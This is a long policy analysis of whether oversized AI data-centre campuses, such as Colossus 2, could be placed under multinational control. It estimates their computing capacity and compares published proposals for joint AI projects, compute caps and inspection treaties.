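# Converting national AI campuses to international or multinational control

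## What an oversized AI campus is and what converting it would mean

An AI campus is a site of data-centre buildings, with its own power supply and AI chips, that runs as a single computing facility. Companies use these campuses to train AI models and then run them for customers. The largest now need about as much electricity as a big city, and most of those that researchers have catalogued are in the United States. If governments agreed to limit the size of a single AI site, the biggest existing campuses could already be over the limit, and someone would have to decide what to do with them. One option is conversion, in which the campus stays where it is and keeps running, but control passes from a company or a single government to several states.

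### A campus of about a gigawatt

From above, a large AI campus looks much like a group of warehouses. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the size of AI sites from satellite images, permits and company filings. Its *Methodology* lists three features that distinguish these sites: banks of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators (usually diesel), and a substation that connects the site to the grid. Inside, the chips sit in racks. One common Nvidia server, the GB200 NVL72, holds 72 of them along with ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment. Cables between the racks let many thousands of chips work on one training job.

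Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, is a good example because its owner, Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), has published chip counts. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), land clearing began in February 2025 and the first 110,000 processors were probably running by October. By June 2026 the site had about 440,000 processors, and a third building had half its roof. Chillers, large dry coolers and a battery facility surround the buildings. Gas turbines for the site are across the state line in Mississippi, which Epoch AI suggests may be because approval was quicker there. The estimated capital cost so far is $35.8 billion.

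Epoch AI gives no staff numbers. Such a site needs electricians, cooling technicians, people to replace failed servers, and guards. The engineers who decide which job runs on which chips can work from another city, so a state would not gain control of the computing by posting its own guards at the gate.

The site's IT power, meaning the electrical capacity that its computing hardware needs, is about 946 megawatts (MW). Getting from there to computing capacity takes four steps:

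1. Divide by 1.14, Epoch AI's allowance for computing equipment outside the AI servers. That leaves 830 MW for the servers.
2. Divide by the server power behind each chip, here about 1.89 kilowatts. That gives 440,000 chips.
3. Multiply by 5 × 10¹⁵, the number of 8-bit operations that one of these chips can perform per second at its peak. The site's total is 2.2 × 10²¹.
4. Divide by 1.979 × 10¹⁵, the same figure for Nvidia's older H100 chip. The result is about 1.11 million H100-equivalents, the unit in which researchers compare sites that use different chips.

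The figure of 1.89 kilowatts per processor is an average, obtained by dividing Epoch AI's estimate of total power by the number of processors. Epoch AI based that total on a SpaceX stock-market filing, which listed 210 MW for the first 110,000 processors, 220 MW for the next 110,000 and over 400 MW for a further 220,000. It then checked the total against equipment visible on the ground and found enough cooling for about 850 MW and enough generation for about 900 MW. These checks support the estimate's approximate size but not its exact value. The estimate excludes the power used by the cooling system. With the multiplier of 1.4 that Epoch AI applies by default to operators other than the big cloud companies, the whole campus could draw about 1.3 gigawatts.

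In mid-2024 the leading sites had only 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI calculates that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 2 is unfinished and is projected to reach 1,531 MW in February 2027. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

### What a cap would measure

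A facility cap is an agreed limit on the computing capacity or power of a single AI site. The reason to limit single sites as well as a country's total is that more capacity in one place makes it easier to train more capable models.

Policymakers already use size thresholds for other purposes. A US Senate bill, S.5054, would require data centres with a demand of 25 MW or more to disclose their water and electricity use, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The minimum size for each of the European Union's planned "AI gigafactories" is 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to the European think tank interface. A cap could be based on power, as in the American bill, or on computing capacity, as in the European plan, and the choice would matter a good deal.

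Whether a campus counts as oversized can depend on whether the cap measures power or computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), dated 6 November, puts the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, first with 1,037 MW, ahead of Colossus 2 with 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate campus at Abilene, Texas, with 824 MW. A report of the same day, listed on Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, calls Colossus 2 the largest in the world because it compares computing capacity. A cap of 1,000 MW would therefore cover New Carlisle but not Colossus 2, while a cap in H100-equivalents set between the two sites' computing capacities would cover only Colossus 2 of the two.

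The choice of unit also affects countries differently. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026). That is roughly 480 per megawatt, compared with nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2. Under a cap on power, a site with Huawei's present chips would reach the limit with well under half the computing of a site with Nvidia's, which Chinese negotiators would presumably notice.

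A treaty would also have to define "one site". Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they are near each other (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart) and share a hardware owner or a facility operator, whether or not a network links them. That definition works for a database, but under a treaty it would encourage an owner to sell one building to a friendly company and claim to have two sites. A definition that counted only networked buildings could also be evaded, because an operator can unplug cables before an inspection and plug them back in afterwards.

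Satellites could not settle whether a campus close to the limit exceeds it. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, and New Carlisle and Colossus 2 differ in power by only a tenth. To decide such cases, states would need the operators' records or people on site.

For a campus that is clearly above the cap, the options are to exempt it, split it into separately run sites that each fit under the limit, remove chips until it fits, or convert it. Conversion leaves the campus above the cap, so it is in effect a conditional exemption, justified only if no single state or company controls the campus.

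### Six things that can change hands

"Taking over" a campus can mean at least six different things, and each can happen without the others:

1. Title, the legal ownership of the land, the buildings or the chips.
2. Operating control, the power to decide day by day what the chips run and who works on site.
3. Joint custody, an arrangement in which the chips can run, move or leave only with the consent of more than one state, whoever owns them.
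4. A right to computing time.
5. Legal jurisdiction, which settles whose courts, police and regulators have authority over the site.
6. A share of the returns.

Several of these are already separate in ordinary business. SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 2, but Anthropic and the coding-tool company Cursor also use them. Title itself can be divided, and campuses often have separate landlords, chip owners and lenders. Epoch AI estimates capital costs of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for the facility, land and utility works. A treaty body that bought the land and buildings but not the chips would have paid for only about a third of the campus, and the owner of the remaining equipment could remove it.

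Governments also treat the use of computing time as separate from ownership, and can restrict who uses a data centre without owning it. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent capacity, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

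Jurisdiction is easy to overlook because a campus that isn't moved remains by default under the law of the host state, the country where it is located. Even within one country, jurisdiction can be split between authorities. Colossus 2, for example, has its computers in Tennessee and turbines in Mississippi.

*The Compute Coalition* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, puts the monthly revenue of a 100 MW site with recent Nvidia chips at nearly $200 million once it reaches full capacity. Scaled up naively, that would be close to $2 billion a month for a site the size of Colossus 2. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the US government to hold a half stake in the largest AI companies, a plan the Washington Examiner attacks in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize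 AI* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying that on economics he and Sanders had things "that aren't that far apart". Latitude Media's *A government stake in AI means taking on the industry's power problem* points out that a passive stake would pay dividends, but the government would need board seats to influence where a company builds and how it buys power. With or without board seats, the new shareholder would be one national government, so the plan is partial nationalisation and not conversion.

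Of the six, control should define conversion. A campus is converted when it stays in place and several states jointly control what its chips may run, with none able to act alone. Either operating control or joint custody can achieve this. Title, computing time, jurisdiction and returns may come with it, but none of them is enough. States cap the size of a site because they worry about what someone could train there, and changing who profits from the site doesn't address that worry.

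None of the six covers model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A company can copy the weights to another site as late as the night before the handover.

### Three hypothetical campuses

Suppose a treaty body buys a campus outright and hires the old company to keep running it. Whether this counts as conversion depends on the contract. It does if the treaty body decides what may run, can check that the company obeys, and can dismiss the company, because the member states then control the campus and the company is their contractor. But if the contract lets the company choose the work for the next fifteen years, the treaty body is only a landlord. The campus has not been converted, since the same company could train the same models on the same chips.

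A campus would also count as converted if the company still owned it but the chips could run only while two states both consented, because neither the company nor the host state could run it alone. This is a weaker form of control, since a state with a veto can stop a training run but cannot order one, and the company still picks the jobs within whatever the two states allow. The veto also has to work in practice. If the host government could restart the chips by calling the operator, the arrangement would not qualify, because the other state would have only a promise instead of custody. A right to inspect without the power to stop anything falls short for the same reason.

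Selling computing time to foreigners does not convert a national campus to international or multinational control, even if they buy most of it. If a French ministry took over Anthropic's computing time at Colossus 2, it would have only a customer's contract. SpaceXAI would still own the chips, and Washington could still cut the ministry off.

### Which states, and has any of them asked?

An arrangement among several states is multinational if it has a few chosen members and international if it is open to all states or nearly all.

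Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue for a multinational coalition of democracies that would speed up each other's data-centre investments, share safety research and agree on incident reporting. None of those measures would take control of an existing site away from its owner. The EU's gigafactories have multinational public backing, but they would be new sites, and more than a year after the announcement no construction had begun.

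In September 2026, the leaders of Norway and Finland called on UN member states to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross agreed thresholds. Norway's prime minister compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The reported text does not mention owning or running computing sites. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 political leaders backed the call and that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

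The absence of the United States from the list matters more for conversion than the list's length. The three largest sites on Epoch AI's ranking are all in the United States, which hosted around 75% of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025. The United States and one other government could convert an oversized campus, while a body of 190 members that excluded the United States might have almost no oversized campuses to convert. However, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers only 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range from 30% to 79%, so it may be missing large sites in other countries.

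A search of news up to early December 2026 found no formal government proposal to convert an existing campus. Trump said at a briefing on 20 November that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) gives no details of them. Trump also said at the briefing that his government would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad.

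The nearest thing to a proposal came from Moscow a week later. Kirill Dmitriev, head of Russia's sovereign investment fund, said he could see Russia, the United States and China having a joint data centre in two to three years, perhaps on cheap Russian energy, according to TASS's *RDIF CEO says could see Russia, US, China working together on joint* (2026). He was describing a new shared site, not the transfer of an existing campus. He named no location, capacity, budget or participating companies. Fakti.bg's *Russia, China and the US discuss joint data center* (2026) says it is unclear whether American or Chinese officials have discussed the idea.

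## The case for handing the largest campuses to one joint project

Dmitriev's data centre would be a joint project, meaning a body that several states set up to develop or run advanced AI together. AI researchers have published more detailed designs for such a body since 2023. Most of these designs start with new facilities instead of existing campuses, but they still matter for conversion, because if an owner loses control of a campus that exceeds a facility cap, somebody has to take it over, and a joint project is the obvious candidate.

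### Why a single project

A company or government that wants to be first to build the most capable AI has a reason to rush its safety work, because whoever slows down may lose the lead. A joint project would not face this pressure if no one else in the world were allowed to train the most advanced models. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) add that an AI system may improve rapidly during training, so tests on the finished model come too late. They conclude that supervisors need to be present from the start and able to abort a run, which requires one centralised facility and a ban on comparable work everywhere else.

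Giving supervisors the power to abort a run does not in itself require a single project, since they could work in five company laboratories as well as in one international one. But a company that stops for three months may find a competitor ahead when it resumes, and a monopoly would not. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) relies heavily on this point. Forethought, a research organisation, defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. It expects that AGI could bring an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up AI research itself, and argues that even being able to pause for a few months at a time during that period could be hugely valuable. A monopoly could also ban particularly dangerous uses and more easily protect its model weights from theft.

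Shared control is also meant to keep any one country from dominating the rest. Forethought reasons that each member of a coalition will fear the others and so demand checks on the project. It adds that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so a group of them is safer than one picked at random. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that a single national leader could secretly order a surprise attack on rivals using advanced AI, but would struggle to persuade allies and companies to join one without the plan leaking. A joint project would also have to tell its members when a training run starts, how long it lasts and how much computing power it uses, and it could share some of that information with rivals to reassure them.

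Both arguments assume that the partners can see what the project is doing and intervene, which depends on its design. Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven properties. He puts the allied project first on five, second on security and last on feasibility, though these rankings are his judgements, not measurements. Forethought calls its support for a joint project tentative, partly because the project might concentrate too much power.

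The argument for converting an existing campus rather than building a new one is that a joint project would get its chips sooner. Advocates of joint projects have mostly not made this argument, but it follows from what they say. Belfield points out that while states were still planning a pilot project, companies would already have ordered the leading generation of chips, so the project would have to commit to buying the next one. A project that took over Colossus 2 would have about 440,000 processors on its first day.

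Taking over the existing campuses would also help enforce the ban on rival work, because the project would control the places where breaking the ban is most tempting. If the project built its own site instead and left the campuses with their owners, somebody would have to monitor every campus for as long as the ban lasted.

### One laboratory and a ban everywhere else

MAGIC, proposed by Hausenloy and colleagues, is the purest version of the idea. It would be a single, highly secure facility, the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. It would start with models at about the level of GPT-4, look for equally capable designs that it could prove safe, and only then move slowly to more capable ones. Any state could join, perhaps with the United States and China as early champions, and members would share the benefits. Access to the most sensitive research would be much more restricted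 than membership. The proposal contains no voting rule or budget.

To enforce the ban, member states would require cloud-computing companies to block training runs above a set size, and would check each other's compliance. They would also restrict exports of AI chips to states that did not join or broke the rules. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) in total for each training run. That was strict even in 2023, since by Belfield's figures GPT-4 had already used twenty times as much.

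With a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, converting the few largest campuses would do little to enforce MAGIC's ban, because far smaller sites could break it. A thousand H100s would reach the threshold in about six days at peak speed, or in under three weeks if they averaged a third of that speed. Belfield estimates that a cluster of that size needs about 1 MW, roughly a thousandth of the power of the New Carlisle campus.

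Forethought's draft treaty instead sets a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP, above which members need the project's approval to train a model. The same thousand chips would need about 16 years at peak speed to reach it. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need two months at peak speed, or about six months at a third of that speed. With a limit that high, anyone who wanted to cheat would have to use a large campus.

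Hausenloy and colleagues concede that better algorithms could let developers build advanced models with less computing, so they propose lowering the computing limit over time. Each reduction would bring more sites under the ban, and the campuses the project had taken over would make up a smaller share of the sites that need monitoring.

MAGIC's proposed location also makes conversion difficult. Hausenloy and colleagues want the facility in a neutral, secure place, and suggest a country like Singapore because it has good relations with both Washington and Beijing. They do not discuss existing campuses, the largest of which are in the United States. Shipping the chips to Singapore would mean dismantling a campus rather than converting it. They also mention a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, which they suggest for scientific diversity but warn would complicate security. That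 variant would suit conversion much better, since the network could include campuses at their current sites.

Related plans from the same period would set rules before creating the institution. *Taking control* (2023) calls for frontier AI work to take place in a secure international facility, with international coordination as the first step towards it. The sixth article of a draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), obliges states only to negotiate in good faith about an organisation for monitoring, enforcement and research. If states signed it, the cap could come into force while they were still negotiating over the body that might take over the oversized campuses.

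*A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024) also starts with national rules, including licences for large models, and then moves on to international institutions, among them a joint laboratory called GUARD. The plan, written for the campaign group ControlAI, aims to deal with the risk of human extinction from AI for at least twenty years.

One reader suggested that GUARD could sell shares and subscriptions as AI companies do, which might win over the industry. The income would help pay for a very expensive campus. But investors and subscribers would want new models soon, and a monopoly was meant to remove that pressure.

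Under the plan, a computing provider or AI developer can be called on to shut down a model in an emergency. A reader objected that the company might hesitate because it would bear the cost, and asked why the regulator should not be able to shut the model down itself. A converted campus raises the same question between governments. If only the operator can turn off the chips, and the operator answers to the host state, the other member states depend on that state's goodwill for a shutdown.

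### A project that the United States would lead

Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, leading Western companies and democratic allies, including Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some EU members. He rejects a joint project with China as neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because of espionage. The project could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and governments would probably borrow to fund it and share the cost with private investors. The computing clusters would be in the United States, with American security agencies in charge of protecting them.

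The allies would have no formal say. Belfield considers consensus, one vote per state, and votes weighted by funding, and finds that each risks either gridlock or the US being outvoted. He thinks it more likely that the US government would decide and consult the others. They could still complain or leave. Leaving is a real threat because companies in the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan supply essential parts of the chip industry, but it would not stop an imminent training run. One government would still control a campus under this partnership, so the campus would not count as converted.

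The plan's "Fold in remaining projects" stage relies on chip sales rather than a takeover of existing sites. Manufacturers would sell the newest chips to the partnership first, or even exclusively. Private developers would keep their campuses, but they would then have to join the partnership or make do with smaller models. Once the partnership had trained a model, it could sell its used chips to licensed companies and public agencies in member states, so hardware would move out of the joint project, the reverse of conversion.

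Belfield also gives a reason to doubt that the US government would take over AI companies outright. Buying them at market price would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would provoke fierce legal and political opposition. This is a strong objection to nationalising companies but a weaker one to buying campuses. The owner of Colossus 2 would surely ask for more than the estimated $35.8 billion the campus has cost so far, but one campus would still cost far less than the whole industry.

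Forethought's proposal would give the allies a larger role. It is modeled on Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, and would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other states and companies could buy in later. China would be welcome as an ordinary member, and Taiwan would be left out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. The founders would pay in proportion to their equity. The project would hire one or more companies to do the development work, and half of its computing would be in the United States and half in other founding states.

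Forethought argues that Washington might agree to a joint project in return for shared costs, foreign talent and first call on the newest chips. Allies could also make threats, such as withholding the machines that chip factories need. Forethought admits that many of these threats look unlikely today and would become plausible only if governments believed that AGI was close. Its main concession to American interests is in the project's voting arrangements.

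### Who could decide alone

Forethought would give 52% of the equity to the United States and 15% to the other founders combined. It would reserve 10% for states "in good standing", meaning those that have stopped training frontier models on their own, and leave 23% for sale to later members. Votes would be proportional to equity. The United States could therefore make ordinary decisions by itself, since they need a simple majority, but major decisions would need two-thirds.

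If every share carries a vote, the United States and the other founders together have 67%, a third of a percentage point more than two-thirds. Each of the eight other founders would hold just under 1.9% if they split their 15% equally. If New Zealand alone refused, the rest would have about 65%, and the United States would need votes from outside the founding group.

Companies may buy equity and receive profits, but only countries may vote. Forethought does not say whether the countries' votes would then be rescaled to total 100%. If they were, and companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could make major decisions alone. It could also do so if companies held only 22 of the 23 points.

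It is also unclear whether the 10% for states in good standing carries votes, because the draft treaty's list of benefits for these non-members includes profits and access to AI models but no influence over decisions. The table below shows the American share of the vote in each case. The figures are calculated from Forethought's percentages, assuming the shares are rescaled, and do not appear in the proposal.

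| Shares without a vote | Votes remaining | US share of votes | Two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 52.0% | No |
| The 10% for states in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | No |
| The 23% for sale, all bought by companies | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Both | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

The United States might even start out with this power, because the project would sell the 23% in stages. If unsold shares carried no votes, the United States would again hold at least 67.5% of the votes on the first day.

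As a safeguard, the main text of the proposal also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree to a major decision. With nine founders that means six, so the United States would have to persuade five others however the votes were counted. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this condition and requires only two-thirds of the vote. That may be an oversight in what Forethought describes as work in progress, but under some readings the omission would give control to the United States instead of sharing it among the members.

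The draft treaty's list of major decisions includes the choice of company, the release of models and changes to the treaty, but not starting or pausing a training run. The United States could therefore apparently decide by itself whether to use the breathing space that justified the monopoly. However, a scaling policy, which needs two-thirds of the vote, could set conditions for a pause, and the main text gives the leadership of every founding member access to kill switches in the data centres.

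### A partnership without the two largest AI powers

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) want a joint project because they worry that countries other than the United States and China will have to depend on foreign AI or go without it. The project's members would be "bridge powers", countries with real strengths in AI but too little computing power to compete alone. They would contribute money, computing power, data or staff, and their access to the results could depend on how much they put in. The Blueprint doesn't set a voting rule, though it favours quick decisions by appointed managers, overseen by member states.

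Of all these designs, the Blueprint makes the most use of existing computing centres. It would coordinate public supercomputers such as Germany's Jupiter, which has 24,000 chips, and later the EU's planned gigafactories, alongside a few core facilities. Members could keep their centres. Abecassis and colleagues point to a method in which national centres contribute to a shared training run while each keeps full control of its own data and machines. Because every state could withdraw its own site, this arrangement would pool computing power without converting the centres to joint control.

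The Blueprint's chart shows that the G7 countries other than the United States had about 79,000 H100-equivalents in total in October 2025. Colossus 2, one of the largest campuses, has fourteen times as many. The chart draws on Epoch AI's incomplete database, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large. Five gigafactories of the minimum size would provide 500,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of what Colossus 2 already has.

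Leading clusters also cost more than projected. Abecassis and colleagues projected that the hardware for one would cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028, though they cautioned against relying too heavily on such figures. Based on Epoch AI's cost figures, the hardware at Colossus 2 alone already costs about $25 billion. Abecassis and colleagues argue that clever algorithms can make up for some missing computing power, and they may be right. But on hardware alone, the bridge powers are much further behind than the Blueprint assumed, which would make a share in an existing American campus more attractive to them.

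The Blueprint, by contrast, advises members to rely as little as possible on computing that is located abroad or belongs to foreign companies, because the host could cut them off. Joint custody might ease that worry, but the United States would first have to agree to it.

### What each design would need before it could convert a campus

MAGIC would have to give up its neutral location or adopt the network variant. It would also need a voting rule, money to pay the current owners, and a list of the campuses it would take over. The draft cap treaty needs an interim arrangement for the period before a joint body exists. States could agree, for example, that an oversized campus may run only with the consent of two named governments until the new organisation is ready. Any plan that introduces the cap before the joint laboratory needs a similar arrangement.

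Belfield's partnership lacks a real veto: at least one ally would need the power to block what runs on the chips, and he expects Washington to refuse that. The partnership would also have to buy or lease the campuses, which stay with their owners under his system of chip sales.

A problem for the Blueprint is that its members may have no campuses above the cap to convert. If the cap were low enough to cover the gigafactories, members could place those under joint control, and the treaty would have to replace each state's right to withdraw its own site. For the American campuses, the partnership could only be a buyer or a junior partner.

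Forethought's design needs the fewest additions. Its draft treaty lets members contribute services or products instead of money, which could presumably include a campus, although the text does not mention this. The project would then need a way to value the campus. If the US government bought Colossus 2 at its estimated capital cost and contributed it to pay for its entire 52% stake, the whole project would be worth about $69 billion, and the other founders would owe about $10 billion in total.

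The rule that half the computing must be outside the United States would be harder to meet. The other founders would have to match Colossus 2 with 1.1 million H100-equivalents of their own, and no group of them has close to that many. The treaty would need a long transition period, or the project would have to move some of the chips abroad.

The project could also pay the campuses' present owners in equity, so that the US government would not have to buy them out. But shares held by companies carry no vote, and if the votes were rescaled to exclude those shares, each campus acquired this way would raise the American share of the vote. Once former owners held 22% of the equity, the United States could make major decisions alone. A treaty that allowed payment in shares would therefore have to require the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, which the draft does not, and extend that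 requirement to decisions about what the chips run.

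## The case for shared supervision without a change of owner

To buy a campus, states must agree on a price, a new owner and a division of votes. They could avoid this by leaving the present owner in place and supervising what it trains, since training is the reason for a cap. If two rival governments can each block a dangerous training run, they are protected against it whether SpaceXAI or a new body in Geneva owns the chips.

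The plans for a joint project strengthen this argument, because both MAGIC and Forethought's project would need someone to monitor the large sites they didn't take over. Inspectors who can monitor those sites can presumably monitor the biggest ones too, in which case a takeover would mostly add expense and delay.

Supervision would also require less of the host state. Washington would have to let Chinese inspectors into Memphis, a major concession, but it wouldn't have to give China a share in America's largest computers, and it would get the same access to Horinger in return. All this assumes that inspectors can tell what the chips are doing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that such checks may be workable, while *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) cautions that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

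### What a campus would have to do under the MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research organisation that wants governments to stop the race towards superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task. Its technical governance team has written a model treaty with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a halt that could last for decades. The treaty limits training runs and puts nearly all AI chips under observation, but it has no facility cap.

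Article V covers any cluster of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A single GB200 NVL72 server is well over that threshold. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would have to find all such clusters on its territory, gather them in facilities it has declared to a Coalition Technical Body, and hand over a register of their locations, quantities and serial numbers. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days. At least at first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips.

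Nobody could move AI chips without 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. A broken chip would count as working until the body certified its destruction. At a site with 440,000 processors, where staff presumably replace failed parts all the time, that would require a more or less permanent inspection office.

The 120-day deadline would be hardest on universities and smaller companies, whose chips might have to move. The owner of an existing campus could declare it without moving the chips. Scher and colleagues expect large data centres to be easy to handle, since intelligence agencies probably know where they are, and they decided against requiring sites to be far from cities. Article V does not require owners to sell, and Article IV refers to training by "entities" within a state's jurisdiction, so a large campus could stay where it is, in private hands. The commentary mentions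 compulsory purchase as one way for the United States to centralise chips, but that seems more likely to affect the owners of scattered clusters.

The technical body could also order a state to concentrate its chips in fewer places, so Colossus 2 might receive chips that belong to other owners. A facility cap would instead encourage more and smaller sites, which take more inspectors to watch. Negotiators who wanted both a cap and this kind of supervision would have to decide which mattered more.

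The rules for training depend on the total FLOP in a run:

- Up to 10²² FLOP, a company needs no permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the state must submit the training code and data beforehand. An American and a Chinese inspector, both physically at the site, must each approve the run in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft bans training, although the technical body may make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. For further training of models that already exist, the ban starts at 10²³.

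A large campus could pass through the middle band in minutes. At peak speed, Colossus 2 would pass 10²² FLOP in under five seconds and 10²⁴, the upper limit, in under eight minutes. At a third of that speed, it would cross the upper limit in about 23 minutes. Inspectors could hardly catch a violation that fast, but they would have more time before the campus produced something comparable to a frontier model. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, Forethought's threshold, would take the whole campus more than five days at peak speed.

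So the draft would leave a site like this with very little to train. Its owner could still run existing models for customers, which the agreement is meant to allow.

### What the two governments would gain

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It would appoint the technical body's director-general, set the budget and decide general policy. The council's decisions would require consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the director-general could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

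Of the six rights that can change hands at a campus, the draft mainly affects joint custody:

| Right | Under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Title | Stays with the owner, if the owner is in a member state |
| Operating control | Stays with the operator, within the limits on training |
| Joint custody | Two states must approve monitored training; the technical body must approve any movement of chips |
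| Computing time | No transfer, though members might offer access to attract other states |
| Jurisdiction | Stays with the host state, which must admit inspectors and enforce the limits |
| Returns | Stay with the owner |

The owner would keep the returns, but they would probably shrink. A company that built a campus to train the next model could sell only access to old ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

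A campus in France or Japan would lose more independence than one in Tennessee, because both required signatures would be foreign. The French and Japanese governments could join the council's debates only if the United States and China invited them. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as reflecting who leads in AI, and they expect the council might grow.

For training, the draft comes close to conversion, since neither power could approve a monitored run alone. But withholding approval would not physically stop a run, because the operator's own staff would still operate the chips. The inspectors could only refuse permission, watch and report. The draft therefore provides for joint inspection without joint ownership or joint operating staff. The technical body could order a run to pause, but Articles III to V do not create an off-switch that two states control jointly.

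Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, which would allow finer control with fewer inspections. Until those exist, the last resort is outside pressure. According to the commentary, other states can more easily disable chips gathered in known places if a member keeps breaking the rules. A government that declared its largest campus would also give its rivals a confirmed target.

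### Plan A and its audited sites

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the American and Chinese governments cooperate to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the plan as a recommendation, not a forecast. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as an arms control deal in which the two countries regulate frontier AI together, so that neither has to fear that the other is cutting corners.

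In Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and ensure that both go to secure data centres that each side can audit. Few companies design AI chips and few factories make them, so the governments can tell these firms to supply only licensed customers and can send inspectors to check. The goal is what *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* calls a "trustless" deal, in which neither country could cheat even if it wanted to.

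*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary, calls the audited centres "whitesites" and gives a target of tracking 98.5% of chips. If the world had only ten times the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the untracked 1.5% would come to about 167,000 H100-equivalents, more than the minimum for one of the EU's planned gigafactories. A cheat would have to bring those chips together to make full use of them, and inspectors or satellites might detect that.

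Plan A gives its supervisors a harder job than the MIRI draft does. According to the same summary, AI development continues quickly in the early 2030s and pauses mid-decade, when models have reached the level of human geniuses. Researchers then work on controlling these systems before anyone deploys millions of them. Inspectors enforcing a near-total ban on large training runs only have to find one to establish a violation, but if large runs are legal, they have to judge whether each one is acceptable, and the two governments may honestly disagree.

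None of these accounts mentions joint ownership of the sites, joint operating staff or a joint off-switch. Alexander describes joint control over the supply of new chips but mutual audits for the sites themselves. An auditor from Beijing could see what an American campus was doing without having any part in running it.

It is also unclear how many existing campuses would survive. A reader's post, *5 Plan A scenarios*, describes the plan as concentrating computing in particular countries outside the agreement, under military watch. If that is right, Colossus 2 would probably lose its chips to a site abroad, which would be closer to dismantling the campus than supervising it.

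Close supervision has a drawback, because a supervisor who understands the work can take the knowledge home. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted Chinese officials and researchers constantly present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones, while both countries restricted what researchers could publish. Another reader objected that both governments would then know about any extremely efficient algorithm and could run it in secret.

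The MIRI draft bars inspectors from taking data or storage devices off site. They could still remember what they read, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaks are a risk. Plan A would instead have developers publish their research ideas, leaving less to steal.

However, publication creates a political problem. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A would give China access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as containment. This objection seems right to the extent that inspectors can check compliance with a deal but cannot settle which country should be ahead under it. But a joint project would face the same dispute and would also have to settle how to divide shares and votes.

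### What American and Chinese experts have proposed

The closest thing to a shared text from the two countries is much more modest. In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals as part of a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have convened since 2019. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* gives an American and a Chinese perspective on acceptable uses of AI in national security.

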